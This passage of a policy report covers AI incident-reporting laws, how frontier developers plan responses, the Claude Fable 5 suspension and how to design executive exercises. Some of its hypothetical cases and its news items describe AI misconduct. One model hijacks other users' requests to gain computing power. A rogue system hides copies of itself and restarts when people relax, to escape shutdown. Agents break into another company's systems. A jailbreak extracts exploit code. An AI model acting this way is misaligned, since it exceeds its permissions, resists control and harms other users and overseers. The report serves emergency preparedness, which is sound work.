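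The Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to a death or serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. This is much broader than the American definition because a single serious injury can be enough, however it came about.

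The Commission published a General-Purpose AI Code of Practice in July 2025. Companies that sign its safety and security chapter agree to make a first report within two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten days for a death, and fifteen days for the other kinds of harm. Each deadline runs from when the company becomes aware of its model's involvement, and reasonable suspicion can be enough. The code lists the copying of model weights as a serious cybersecurity breach, so a signatory would have five days to report such a theft. No American state requires a report of it until someone is hurt.

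Signatories must also send updates at least every four weeks while an incident remains unresolved, submit a final report within 60 days of resolving it, and record a root cause analysis. Signing is voluntary, but a company that does not sign must still comply with Article 55 and show the Commission that it does so by other means.

Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

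| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 | EU, AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **What to write about response** | A published framework that covers it | The same, "in detail" | As in California, from 2028 | Records of serious incidents and corrective measures |
| **What to report** | Critical safety incidents | Critical safety incidents | Critical safety incidents | Serious incidents |
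| **Clock starts** | Discovery | Determination, or facts supporting a reasonable belief | Facts supporting a reasonable belief | Awareness of the model's involvement (code) |
| **Time allowed** | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours; the same 24 hours | 72 hours; the same 24 hours | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code |
| **Who receives it** | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security; Attorney General | AI Office; national authorities where appropriate |
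| **Largest fine** | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of turnover or €15 million |
| **Exercise required** | No | No | No | No |

### Provisions that come close to a test

Some of the laws contain duties that resemble testing a plan or involving executives. The Illinois Act comes closest to requiring a test. From 2028, a large developer must hire an independent auditor every year to check its compliance with the section of the Act that requires the framework. The auditor must assess the company's internal controls in detail, including its "designation and empowerment of senior personnel" responsible for implementing them. The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days.

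An auditor could use this power to ask who may withdraw a model and whether that person has ever practised making that decision. But the Act requires the auditor to check compliance with its own provisions, which do not mention exercises. The auditor would have stronger grounds to ask about exercises if the company had promised them in its framework.

According to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*, safety protocols previously had to designate senior personnel responsible for compliance. The amended Act requires only "internal governance practices". The final text of Part 500 similarly dropped the drafts' mention of the chief executive. Companies may still choose to involve senior people in both cases.

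New York and Illinois require a large developer to give the state a first, second and third point of contact, a sensible precaution in case one person is unreachable. But the contacts' duty is to receive government inquiries, and they need not be senior or have any authority over the company's models.

The California and Illinois texts mention officers and directors mainly in their whistleblower provisions. Large developers must give employees responsible for these risks an internal channel for raising concerns anonymously, and must share the concerns and the company's responses with officers and directors at least quarterly. These reports may alert executives to a danger before an incident, but they don't give them practice in responding to one.

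The EU code asks signatories to assign responsibility for systemic risk at several levels of management, and its security measures include tests in which people try to break into the company's systems. These tests give executives no practice deciding how to respond to an intruder, and neither do the simulated attacks on European banks.

Law firms and compliance guides often recommend more than the laws require. The National Law Review guide suggests that a simulated incident can test whether staff recognise a reportable event and quickly reach people with authority to decide. This is good advice, particularly with a 72-hour reporting deadline, but the RAISE Act does not require developers to follow it.

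### New York's DIGIT office

New York is the most likely of the three states to add detail, because it has given a new office the power to make rules. The Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT) is part of the Department of Financial Services, which also writes and enforces Part 500. In September 2026, Hochul appointed DIGIT's first full-time employee, Marc Gilman, as deputy director for the RAISE Act. According to WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines*, department staff with expertise in cybersecurity, AI and technology regulation were already working on the law.

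In November 2026 the state opened a portal where large developers must register by 1 January 2027. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* names OpenAI and Anthropic among the companies that must use it. Every large developer must file a disclosure statement identifying its owners and contacts, renew it at least every two years, and pay a share of the cost of administering the Act.

The statute divides enforcement between DIGIT and the Attorney General, although the sponsor's announcement, the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*, describes an office that will enforce the law. DIGIT receives and reviews incident reports, but the Attorney General must go to court to seek the fines of up to $1 million or $3 million. DIGIT can itself fine a developer $1,000 a day for failing to file its disclosure statement or to correct false information in it. The department has much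 more direct power over a bank that breaks Part 500. On 17 November the Attorney General announced a unit dedicated to enforcing AI law, according to the National Law Review guide.

DIGIT may adopt whatever rules it needs to implement the Act. It may also consider further reporting or publication requirements, and the Act's examples include providing information after a critical safety incident and sending frameworks to the office. A rule requiring developers to submit an after-action report would easily fall within this power. It is less certain that DIGIT could require a yearly exercise. DIGIT could argue that a developer cannot show how it handles incidents "in detail" without testing its plan. A developer could reply that the Act requires only a description and a report, and that the legislature could have required more if it had wanted to.

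The National Law Review guide describes narrower guidance, under which developers must file their summaries of internal risk within 30 days of the end of each calendar quarter and may amend an incident report as they learn more. The guide mentions no DIGIT rule on the content of response plans or on exercises. The department's experience with Part 500 gives it a model for such a rule, but as of early December it had not announced any plan to apply its yearly test to AI developers.

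Hochul also launched the New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research at Binghamton University in November, with more than 80 scientists. The centre will test advanced AI systems and work with DIGIT to review companies' frameworks. Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models* reports that the centre can study only what companies disclose publicly. If so, its reviewers could notice that a published framework omits exercises, but they could not tell whether the company's actual plan works. Hochul has said she will look for more ways to strengthen the state's AI safety laws in the coming months, according to CBS News' *Gov. Hochul establishes New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research*.

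### Disclosure and emergency powers

SB 53 has no emergency-response mechanism, a serious weakness in a law whose reports go to an emergency agency. The Office of Emergency Services must review the reports and may pass them to other parts of government. The law sets no deadline for the review, so if a developer reported on a Friday evening that a model had escaped its control and injured people, the office would not be required to do anything that weekend. It also does not give the office power to inspect the developer, order it to restrict a model or coordinate the actions of several companies.

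The New York and Illinois laws have the same gap. The AI Act is stronger here, since the Commission can request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and can fine it for not complying. US nuclear regulators can go further and shut down a reactor.

In 2024, Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a more demanding bill than SB 53 that would have required developers to be able to shut down their models completely. Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models* notes that critics had called SB 1047's mandates heavy-handed, and describes SB 53 as a strategic shift. After signing SB 53, Newsom presented it as a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

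There is a reasonable case for requiring disclosure first. The California Legislature argues in SB 53's opening findings that lawmakers should build evidence, draw on the industry's expertise and avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. Officials have little experience of AI emergencies and might order the wrong thing. Ordering a developer to withdraw a model, for example, could disable the defences of customers who rely on it. Published frameworks at least let outsiders compare companies and see which practices are common. Developers had already begun to publish such frameworks voluntarily, so the law could make an existing practice compulsory and set fines for companies that did not follow their own frameworks.

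In a memorandum quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), Hochul objected that the original RAISE Act would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity". She had a point about the old definition of an incident, under which a company would have had to estimate whether each unauthorised access raised the risk of a catastrophe, which is harder than recognising bodily injury. But the amended Act is no more specific about the response to an incident, which it covers in a single line.

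These arguments explain why legislators did not prescribe the contents of a plan much better than they explain why legislators did not require a test. A state can require a company to rehearse its response to stolen weights once a year without knowing what the ideal response is. Auditors of the North American power grid already check little more than when a company tested its plan and what it recorded afterwards. A similar rule for AI developers would cost a company with $500 million in revenue very little, though it would not guarantee a good exercise.

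## What a frontier developer's response plan contains

AI laws largely leave frontier developers to decide what their response plans say. O'Brien and colleagues outlined such a plan in 2023, in their framework for correcting deployed models. They took its four stages from cybersecurity: preparation, monitoring and analysis, execution, and recovery with follow-up. Preparation matters most, because a company loses time if it has to work out during an incident who may switch off its main product.

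Later work has mostly added to this outline. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a report for the research organisation RAND, urges governments to help protect model weights, and both governments and developers to build strong safety cultures. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) addresses the extreme case, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible.

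*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) draws on the views of more than 20 experts from industry, government and civil society. The experts ranked response frameworks and playbooks third for cost-effectiveness, but not among the ten most important priorities. Three years after O'Brien and colleagues wrote, Gekker and colleagues still describe response practices as fragmented and sometimes improvised.

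### Threat models and triggers

A plan starts from threat models, which trace a possible catastrophe back to specific weaknesses, such as a careless insider or a safeguard that users can bypass. For each one, the developer decides what evidence would trigger a response and what that response would be.

O'Brien and colleagues give the example of a model that makes biological weapons easier to design. The trigger is demonstrable evidence that someone has used the model to design a dangerous new pathogen, or has used similar capabilities to design a harmless organism. Including harmless organisms lets the developer act before anyone has designed a weapon. The company then calls an emergency meeting and decides whether to restrict the model to an allowlist (a list of approved users) of only those customers whose safety depends on it. If it does, everyone else gets an older model until the company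 has fixed the problem.

A threat may need several triggers, including ones based on what the model can do in related fields such as virology. No list of threats will be complete, so O'Brien and colleagues also want staff to have a general procedure for unforeseen behaviour. The procedure would cover how to judge severity, which temporary restrictions staff can impose while they investigate, and whom to call.

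### Monitoring and severity levels

Alerts can come from repeated tests of the deployed model, automatic scanning of what users send and receive, complaints, outside researchers or the news. Staff classify each alert as a real incident, a harmless event such as an authorised security test, or a false alarm. If there are too many false alarms, staff may stop treating alerts as emergencies.

A trigger can also be too slow. In one of O'Brien and colleagues' hypothetical cases, a model with internet access begins to give answers unrelated to users' requests at 1 a.m. The developer has set an automatic cut-off for when users mark 3% of responses as unsatisfactory. About 15% of responses are wrong in the first hour, but other software receives nine-tenths of those, so users can mark no more than about 1.5% of responses as unsatisfactory. The cut-off operates only when the share of wrong answers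 reaches about 30%, at around 3 a.m. The developer could have caught the fault much earlier by measuring errors in automated traffic too.

Investigators also need records. Anthropic requires 30-day retention of customer data for Claude Fable 5, a model it released in June 2026, so it can study attempts to defeat the safeguards. The company acknowledges in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* that this policy "carries real costs" with customers.

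After confirming an incident, staff assign it a severity level, which determines how far up the company they escalate it and how drastic the response can be. O'Brien and colleagues suggest labels such as low, medium, high and critical but do not define them. China's 2025 emergency guidelines for generative AI also use four levels, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026).

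Gruetzemacher instead sorts incidents by what it would take to contain them:

- **Class 0:** measures that affect no more than a single data centre, such as isolating one system.
- **Class 1:** significant restrictions on infrastructure, such as shutting down cloud regions or parts of a network.
- **Class 2:** emergency shutdown of critical infrastructure such as electricity, at a near-certain catastrophic cost.

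Developers can generally handle only Class 0 by themselves. The scale is built around hypothetical catastrophes and would not help rank ordinary misuse, but it does show that a developer's plan should cover when to tell the government that the company can no longer contain the problem alone.

### Deployment corrections, from mildest to strongest

O'Brien and colleagues sort deployment corrections into five groups, which a developer can combine. They do not estimate how quickly a developer could reverse each one, so the last column of this table is a rough judgement.

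| Correction | Examples | Cost to legitimate users | Time to undo |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Banning users** | Suspending an account or a group of accounts | None for most; serious for anyone banned by mistake | Minutes |
| **Limiting use** | Capping requests per hour, or the number of users or applications | Heavy users slow down, and agents may stop mid-task | Minutes, once the cause is fixed |
| **Removing features** | Filtering outputs, shortening the text a model can consider, ending customers' ability to retrain it | Some harmless requests fail, as do products that need the feature | Minutes for a setting; weeks or more if the model was retrained |
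| **Restricting uses** | Barring high-stakes applications, or stopping the model from browsing the web | Particular industries or products lose the service | Days or more, as customers reconnect |
| **Withdrawal** | Taking the model off the market, perhaps with earlier versions | Everyone loses the model, and dependent products may break | Days to months; never if the developer destroys the weights |

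Even a ban, the mildest correction, tells an attacker that the company has noticed him, so security teams sometimes prefer to watch for a while first to learn who he is and how he got in. Waiting makes sense with a thief probing a network, but much less if the model is about to give an attacker a pathogen design, because the company cannot take the information back.

The time needed to reverse a setting can also be a poor guide to how long it will stay in place. In the scenario where agents help to destabilise a small country, the developer restores its old hourly limit on requests for everyone except safety-critical customers. It could remove the limit again in moments, but keeps it for several months while it identifies the people responsible and improves its tracking.

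In February 2024, Google temporarily stopped its Gemini model from generating images of people after a problem with the content, as Zhang and colleagues note. Users could still use the rest of the service. Removing a single feature works only when the developer knows which feature is causing the harm and can separate it from the others.

An allowlist is harder to place on the scale. O'Brien and colleagues group it with user bans, but for most customers, an allowlist imposed in an emergency amounts to a withdrawal. It can also fail if attackers break into approved customers' accounts. In another of their cases, attackers use one company's leaked model to defeat the safeguards on a second company's model, which starts to give out dangerous biological information. The second company considers keeping approved customers connected, but cuts off everyone because the attackers could take over those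 customers' accounts.

Gekker and colleagues add several actions that the 2023 list omits or names only in general terms. A developer can isolate the servers that run a model, freeze the systems that retrain it, or return to an earlier saved version known to be safe. These actions matter more if someone may have tampered with the model itself, because restricting its users would not repair it.

### Who may act

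O'Brien and colleagues want the plan to state who has authority over each correction. They raise three questions instead of recommending how a company should divide that authority.

A response plan has to settle how much to automate. A filter has to block a pathogen design automatically, because a human reviewer would respond too late. But automatic rules miss dangers that their designers did not foresee, so staff also need a way to act when no threshold has been crossed.

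A company must also decide how widely to share the power to stop a service. Any worker on Toyota's production line could pull the "Andon cord" to pause it, and Amazon lets customer-support staff remove a defective product from sale. Sharing this power makes it less likely that one manager will hold up a warning, but more likely that someone will stop the service needlessly. Cutting off a model that hospitals use would also do much more harm than briefly pausing car production.

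The third question is how binding the plan should be. A company can build some responses into its software. For the rest, public commitments or government penalties can make it harder for executives to abandon the plan under pressure.

Gekker and colleagues also call for clear authority to take disruptive steps such as disabling applications. The table below shows one way a developer might write that authority down. No developer or law uses it, and its time limits are assumptions. Each limit starts when the evidence reaches the person on duty.

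| Illustrative level | Evidence needed | Who may act alone, and how far | Longest delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1. Low** | An account has broken the usage policy, with no sign of serious harm | Duty analyst may suspend the account | 24 hours |
| **2. Moderate** | Staff have reproduced a way round a safeguard, but it offers little that other tools do not | Shift lead may limit use, tighten filters or switch off a feature | 4 hours |
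| **3. High** | Credible signs that the model is substantially helping someone to cause mass harm, or a serious fault is spreading and nobody knows why | Head of security, or a named deputy, may impose an allowlist and move other users to an older model | 1 hour |
| **4. Critical** | Serious harm is under way or imminent, or a level 3 restriction has failed | Chief executive, head of security or either one's deputy may withdraw the model; the shift lead may do so if none of them answers within 15 minutes | 30 minutes |

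Each higher level in the table requires worse signs but not firmer proof. At level 4, the failure of a restriction is enough, even if nobody can explain it. The company will therefore sometimes withdraw a model that turns out to be safe. To limit unnecessary withdrawals, O'Brien and colleagues advise a low bar for gentle responses and a high bar for shutdown. A company more concerned about false alarms could require more evidence at level 4.

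The table also covers only restrictions. Restoring a model should take more people and more evidence, because a mistaken restoration can repeat the harm.

In the unrelated-answers case, the automatic cut-off leaves a small group of essential customers connected, and about 15% of their responses are still wrong. Staff study these until 5 a.m. and conclude that someone has hacked the service. The chief executive and the head of security are asleep. The team lead consults the playbook and shuts the model down without asking anyone. Under the illustrative table, the failed restriction would have raised the case to level 4 soon after 3 a.m., and the lead would have had to act by about 3:30. Essential customers would have lost service earlier, and staff would have known less about the cause.

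Later tests show there was no outside hacker. A user had asked the model to develop an antiviral drug, and the model had hijacked other users' requests to get more computing power.

This complicates one of Gruetzemacher's main recommendations. He separates accidental loss of control, where systems interact in ways nobody intended, from adversarial loss of control, where an AI system works against the people trying to stop it. For accidents, he recommends circuit-breakers that operate automatically and reset quickly, like the rules that halt trading when a stock market falls sharply. Against an adversary, he recommends escalation, in which people authorise stronger and stronger measures and keep each in place until they have verified that the threat is gone.

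The distinction is useful, but the staff on duty at 5 a.m. could not have known which case they faced. A plan could let them use a quick circuit-breaker in either case, but forbid a quick reset until someone has ruled out an adversary.

### Fallbacks and outside contacts

A fallback is what customers use when the model is unavailable, such as an older model, ordinary software or human staff. O'Brien and colleagues want developers to agree on fallbacks with safety-critical customers in advance and write them into contracts, along with the developer's right to restrict the model. A hospital, for example, would need time to train replacement staff before a model is withdrawn.

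An older model is often the simplest fallback, though it may share the fault. In the antiviral case, the developer refuses to bring back any earlier model until it has checked each one for the same behaviour. A plan that relies on an older model should therefore include a second fallback that does not use AI.

Gruetzemacher argues that a circuit-breaker should "fail safe", meaning that it disconnects the system if someone compromises the breaker. That is probably right for the model's developer, but for a customer whose emergency service runs on the model, disconnection is safe only if the fallback works.

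The contact list depends on the threat model. O'Brien and colleagues suggest CISA for cyber incidents and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention for biological ones. The list should also include:

- companies that supply the developer's computers, which may be able to cut power or access
- business partners that hold a copy of the weights
- other developers whose models may have the same weakness
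- safety-critical customers, who should hear before the general public

Cloud companies may be able to stop a model that its developer no longer controls. Drawing on the RAND report, Zhang and colleagues point out that these companies can suspend the hardware the model would need to spread. Zhang and colleagues also suggest that developers vet outside experts before they need to call on them, because their backgrounds would be hard to check during an emergency.

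Contacting competitors is more awkward. Software companies disclose flaws mainly to inform their own users, but frontier developers may need to discuss fixes with their rivals. O'Brien and colleagues think this may take outside incentives, such as regulation. Legally required reports are separate, and a developer should not wait for its lawyers to finish one before calling someone who can help.

### Restoring service and learning from the incident

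In the pathogen case, closing the user's account contains the incident unless he has already circulated the design. Either way, the developer still has to change the model so that other users cannot do the same, then check that the fix works and causes no new problems. O'Brien and colleagues would set an "extremely high bar" for redeploying a model shown to be capable of catastrophic failure, and would ideally have outside auditors test it first.

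Gruetzemacher similarly argues that if authorities reconnect a network before removing a rogue AI system, they return to where they started. He imagines a system that hides copies of itself on consumer devices and restarts when the news suggests that people are relaxing. This scenario is speculative, but removing the threat before reconnecting is sensible in ordinary incidents too. He also suggests bringing systems back in a restricted "safe mode" while staff check them.

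However, many service agreements promise that a product will be available for a minimum share of the time, so every additional day of testing may cost the developer money. O'Brien and colleagues recommend including exceptions for emergencies in these agreements and settling refund terms before release, so that nobody has to weigh refunds against safety during an incident.

The after-action review should establish the root cause and why the company's threat models missed it. O'Brien and colleagues suggest including auditors or even competitors, who know the technology and have less reason to be lenient. Zhang and colleagues recommend "blameless" reviews, which look for failures without punishing people, because the employees closest to an incident will then be more honest about it. These suggestions may conflict because an engineer may speak less freely in front of a competitor.

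### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026 Anthropic withdrew its newest models from every customer three days after launch because of a government order. It had released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June, with heavy safeguards against use in cyberattacks. It had also given Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive security work.

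At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a US export control directive that took effect immediately. According to Anthropic's statement that day, the directive barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using either model inside or outside the United States. It did not mention American users, but Anthropic decided it could comply only by cutting off everyone. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time.

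The letter contained no details about the national security concern. Anthropic later said the order came after the government learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a jailbreak (a way of prompting a model that gets around its safeguards). They used it to get Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic had not mentioned the exploit code in its first statement.

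Anthropic complied but argued that a narrow jailbreak did not justify recalling a product deployed to hundreds of millions of people, and that the same standard "would essentially halt all new model deployments" across the industry. In its tests, several less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and every model could produce the same exploit code. If those results are right, withdrawing Fable 5 deprived attackers of very little they could not find elsewhere. But Anthropic had a strong commercial interest in that conclusion, and its posts give the government's reasoning only as Anthropic understood it.

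Customers lost access to the two models and were given no return date. Vercel, which resells access to AI models, told users in *Claude Fable 5 access suspended on AI Gateway* that it did not know "if or when" Fable 5 would be restored. Anthropic's other models kept working, so most customers had an obvious fallback. Few could have come to depend on Fable 5 in the three days it was available, and a withdrawal six months later would probably have been much more disruptive.

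Service returned in stages. Anthropic reviewed the report with the government and Amazon, and trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that monitors conversations and blocks dangerous requests. Anthropic says the classifier stops the reported technique in over 99% of cases. On 26 June, the government approved the return of Mythos 5 to some US organisations. TechRadar's *Anthropic’s Fable 5 is back after US shutdown it called 'a misunderstanding'* reports that the Commerce Department lifted the restrictions, and Anthropic dates this to 30 June, 18 days after the order. Fable 5 returned to users worldwide on 1 July, though customers who reached it through other companies' cloud services had to wait for Anthropic to reconnect them.

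The repair, a new classifier, blocks more harmless requests during routine programming and sends them to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The response therefore went from a full withdrawal to a feature restriction, which might have been the proportionate response from the start. It is impossible to know whether Anthropic could have trained the classifier quickly enough to satisfy the government without a suspension.

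A response plan written only around the developer's own decisions would not have covered this case. Anthropic needed someone who could interpret a legal order on a Friday evening. It also needed a way to separate users by nationality, which it did not have. Collecting that information would have required hundreds of millions of people to prove their citizenship to use a chatbot. A ban on foreign employees, like the one in this order, could also exclude some of the engineers or deputies the plan relies on.

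The dispute was mainly about severity, and the industry had no agreed way to measure it. Anthropic has since proposed, with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, to score a jailbreak on four criteria:

1. how far it takes a user beyond what existing tools can do
2. how many different kinds of attack it makes possible
3. how little effort it takes to turn it into an attack
4. how easily others could discover or obtain it

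Going by Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would score very low on the first. A common scale would have given the two sides something more specific to argue about, though it would not have settled who was right.

### Why companies hesitate to withdraw a model

O'Brien and colleagues expect developers to restrict models too late, or to set too high a threshold for doing so. Withdrawing a model can break customers' products and damage the developer's reputation. The developer loses income during the outage, and some customers who switch to a competitor will not come back. Customers may also sue if their contracts did not reserve the developer's right to withdraw the model.

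They expect this reluctance to grow as more products come to depend on a model. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours in 2016, and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days in 2022, but hardly anyone had built anything on them.

Their remedies for these costs are mostly ordinary good practice: offering a substitute, explaining the reason, compensating customers, and writing contracts that allow restrictions. These measures probably work best for short outages, since a contract that can protect a developer from a lawsuit doesn't keep a customer's product running.

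Competition is a harder problem. A cautious company that withdraws a model loses customers to a less cautious rival, which may be selling something equally dangerous. Openly available models may also soon match it, which makes withdrawing the model seem pointless. Fable 5 may be an example. According to Anthropic's tests, competitors' models that stayed on sale could do what the government had objected to.

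O'Brien and colleagues suggest that developers work out a common response through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, and that governments penalise companies that fail to withdraw a dangerous model. They also mention a mutual insurance pool, like those that shipowners use, which would cover part of a member's losses if it had to withdraw a model. The pool would directly reduce the cost of caution, but its members would need rules to stop a careless company from relying on the others to pay for its mistakes. O'Brien and colleagues offer these as ideas to explore and say that the underlying problems will take significant work to solve.

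### What developers have published

Developers' public commitments are firmer about precautions before a release than about emergency response. The 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its main safety framework, says OpenAI does not deploy a model that reaches its "High" capability threshold until the associated risks are "sufficiently minimized". The same standard applies during development to a model that reaches the "Critical" threshold, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it.

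OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, recommends safeguards, but management makes the final decisions, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. The policy also lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable protections.

OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework* addresses specific legal obligations. Its section on critical safety incidents covers detection and triage, then investigation, mitigation and response, and finally external reporting. Another section assigns responsibility for managing risk.

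These arrangements were changing in August 2026, after OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI said the incident and early evidence about a forthcoming model had made stronger monitoring and containment more urgent. OpenAI paused its largest planned training run of one kind and was preparing another version of the Preparedness Framework, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

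That month OpenAI also dissolved its Preparedness team, which had monitored catastrophic risks, and gave the work to other groups, according to an AI-generated summary in OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026). A reorganisation need not weaken a response, but if a plan lists a disbanded team as a contact, the developer needs to correct it the same day.

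Anthropic made its most specific promises about emergencies after the Fable 5 suspension. For the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that attackers are using to devastate power grids or banks, Anthropic says it "will immediately begin deploying preliminary mitigations upon confirmation of severity". It is also creating a team to monitor the main channels for jailbreak reports 24 hours a day, and has promised to quickly notify the government of significant jailbreaks.

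Anthropic does not say who confirms the severity, how long confirmation may take, or whether the mitigations could include withdrawing the model. A promise to act "immediately" means little if confirmation takes a week. The promises apply only to jailbreaks and misuse, so they would not cover a model that acts dangerously by itself.

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a pledge to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate, citing collective action problems, as Zhang and colleagues report. The policy director of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, worried that without clear thresholds, risk could rise gradually and nobody would react. Anthropic's reason is much the same as the one O'Brien and colleagues give for companies' reluctance to withdraw a model. They say a company that stops alone may lose ground without making the world safer.

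Zhang and colleagues also quote commitments to inform governments. Google DeepMind will "share information with appropriate government authorities" when a model reaches one of its critical capability levels. Anthropic committed to "notify a relevant U.S. Government entity" about models that need more than its basic level of security, though that wording may predate the February revision. Both commitments concern what a model can do and don't specify who would restrict a model already on sale.

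None of these commitments includes a drill. Zhang and colleagues recommend that developers regularly rehearse past incidents and near misses. For Anthropic, a government order that arrives late on a Friday would be an obvious first scenario.

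## How an executive exercise is designed, run and judged

Whoever designs an executive exercise should choose which decision to test before choosing a scenario. For example, the exercise could test who at the company may cut off every customer to obey a legal order, and how long that person has to decide. The designer could then use the government order that suspended Claude Fable 5 on a Friday evening as the scenario. If the designer started with that scenario instead, participants could spend an afternoon discussing export law, reporters and angry customers without learning much.

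Foard, the exercise director at Booz Allen, told Hurley that he asks clients why they want an exercise. He hopes to hear about a specific weakness, such as a poor plan for communicating in a crisis.

### Objectives for engineers and for executives

The designer next turns the decision into a measurable objective. Kentucky Emergency Management's *HSEEP Course Activities Guide* (2022), a training guide for planning exercises under the US doctrine, calls for objectives that name specific tasks and a standard of performance. The objective could be "Decide which users to cut off within 45 minutes of receiving the order", but not "Improve coordination in a crisis", because nobody could tell afterwards whether the company had done that.

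Planners have to set the standard for judging an exercise before it starts, or the evaluators will be tempted to approve whatever happened. Harvard School of Public Health's *Public Health Emergency Preparedness Exercise Evaluation Toolkit* advises planners to consider evaluation from the first step of the design. CYGNVS, which sells an incident-response platform, gives similar advice in a white paper that Hurley describes, and suggests measuring response times and checking whether staff escalated the problem to the right people.

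The table shows how objectives for engineers and executives might differ for the Friday order. Its time limits are illustrative.

| | Technical staff | Executives |
|---|---|---|
| **Objective** | Block the model on every route customers use, within 60 minutes of the instruction | Decide which users to cut off, within 45 minutes of the order |
| **Main difficulty** | Finding every route, including other companies' cloud services | Choosing with little information and a large cost either way |
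| **Suitable exercise** | A drill or functional exercise on a copy of the service | A tabletop exercise |
| **Proof of success** | Test requests fail on every route | A recorded decision and reasons, from someone with the authority to make it |

It is better to run the engineers' technical drill before the executive exercise and give the executives the time it actually took to block the model. If a company puts both groups in one tabletop exercise, the engineers will probably say they can block the model within an hour, and the executives will plan around a figure nobody has checked.

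### Participants and injects

The people who would make the decisions in a real incident have to attend, along with the deputies who would stand in for them if they were unreachable. If the chief executive sends her chief of staff to make scheduling easier, the company learns only how the chief of staff would decide. A few others should attend for their expertise, such as a lawyer and an engineer who can say what is technically possible. To test a deputy, the facilitator can let the chief executive make the early decisions, then announce that she is on a flight and ask her to watch in silence.

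The scenario should put the company under strain at a bad moment. Betsy Soehren Jones, who runs exercises for energy companies, told Hurley that a utility is weakest during a storm, which is when a hostile state would attack. For an AI developer, the equivalent might be the week of a major launch. Foard also warned that the systems people rely on to coordinate may be unavailable during an incident. A developer whose staff use its newest model to search logs and write code could have to respond without that model.

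Each inject should force one decision. The template below covers everything a designer needs to settle in advance, and is filled in for a fictional developer that gets an order like the one Anthropic received.

| Inject | Decision forced | Who decides | Evidence available | Time allowed | Pass condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Friday, 5:30 p.m.** A government order bars foreign nationals from using the newest model, with immediate effect and no reason given. | Whom to cut off | Chief executive | The order; a lawyer's first reading; the company knows the nationality of 4% of users | 45 minutes | One person chooses and records why, and the choice obeys the order as the lawyer reads it |
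| **6:30 p.m.** A hospital group says its patient helpline runs on the model. The chief executive is on a flight. | What the hospital will use instead | Named deputy | The contract; a fallback listed in the plan, with no record of a test | 20 minutes | The deputy acts without waiting for the chief executive, and somebody finds out whether the fallback works |
| **7:15 p.m.** A reporter has the order and asks whether the model is dangerous. | What to say, and whom to tell first | Named deputy | The order; no technical findings from the government | 30 minutes | The statement contains only confirmed facts, and safety-critical customers hear before the public |
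| **9 p.m.** Engineers offer to restore service to users whose nationality they think they know. | Restore or wait | The two people whose approval the plan requires | A check of 200 accounts, of which 6 were wrong | 60 minutes | Nobody restores the model until it meets the plan's conditions |

The facilitator should release some of the evidence only if someone asks for it. In the first inject, for instance, participants might have to ask how many users' nationalities the company knows. The notes will then show whether they looked for the fact their decision depended on.

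The pass conditions mostly concern how people decide. Experienced executives could disagree about what to tell the reporter, and a designer who rewarded one answer would teach participants to guess what she wanted. Nuclear inspectors grade the decision itself, but nobody yet knows enough about AI emergencies to do that. A company can therefore pass by making a poor decision promptly and writing down its reasons. A designer can partly prevent this by ruling out clearly bad choices, as the last pass condition does.

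An exercise should use any time limits set in the company's own plan. At OpenAI, responders must pause activity unless they identify a false alarm within 30 minutes, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026). An exercise could test whether they pause or ask for more time when an alarm is still ambiguous after 29 minutes.

### Running and scoring it

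An exercise needs separate people for three jobs. A facilitator delivers the injects and keeps the discussion moving, an expert answers factual questions about the scenario, and at least one evaluator takes notes without joining in. A facilitator who also takes notes will miss things, particularly the moment when a group assumes it has made a decision because it has been talking for half an hour.

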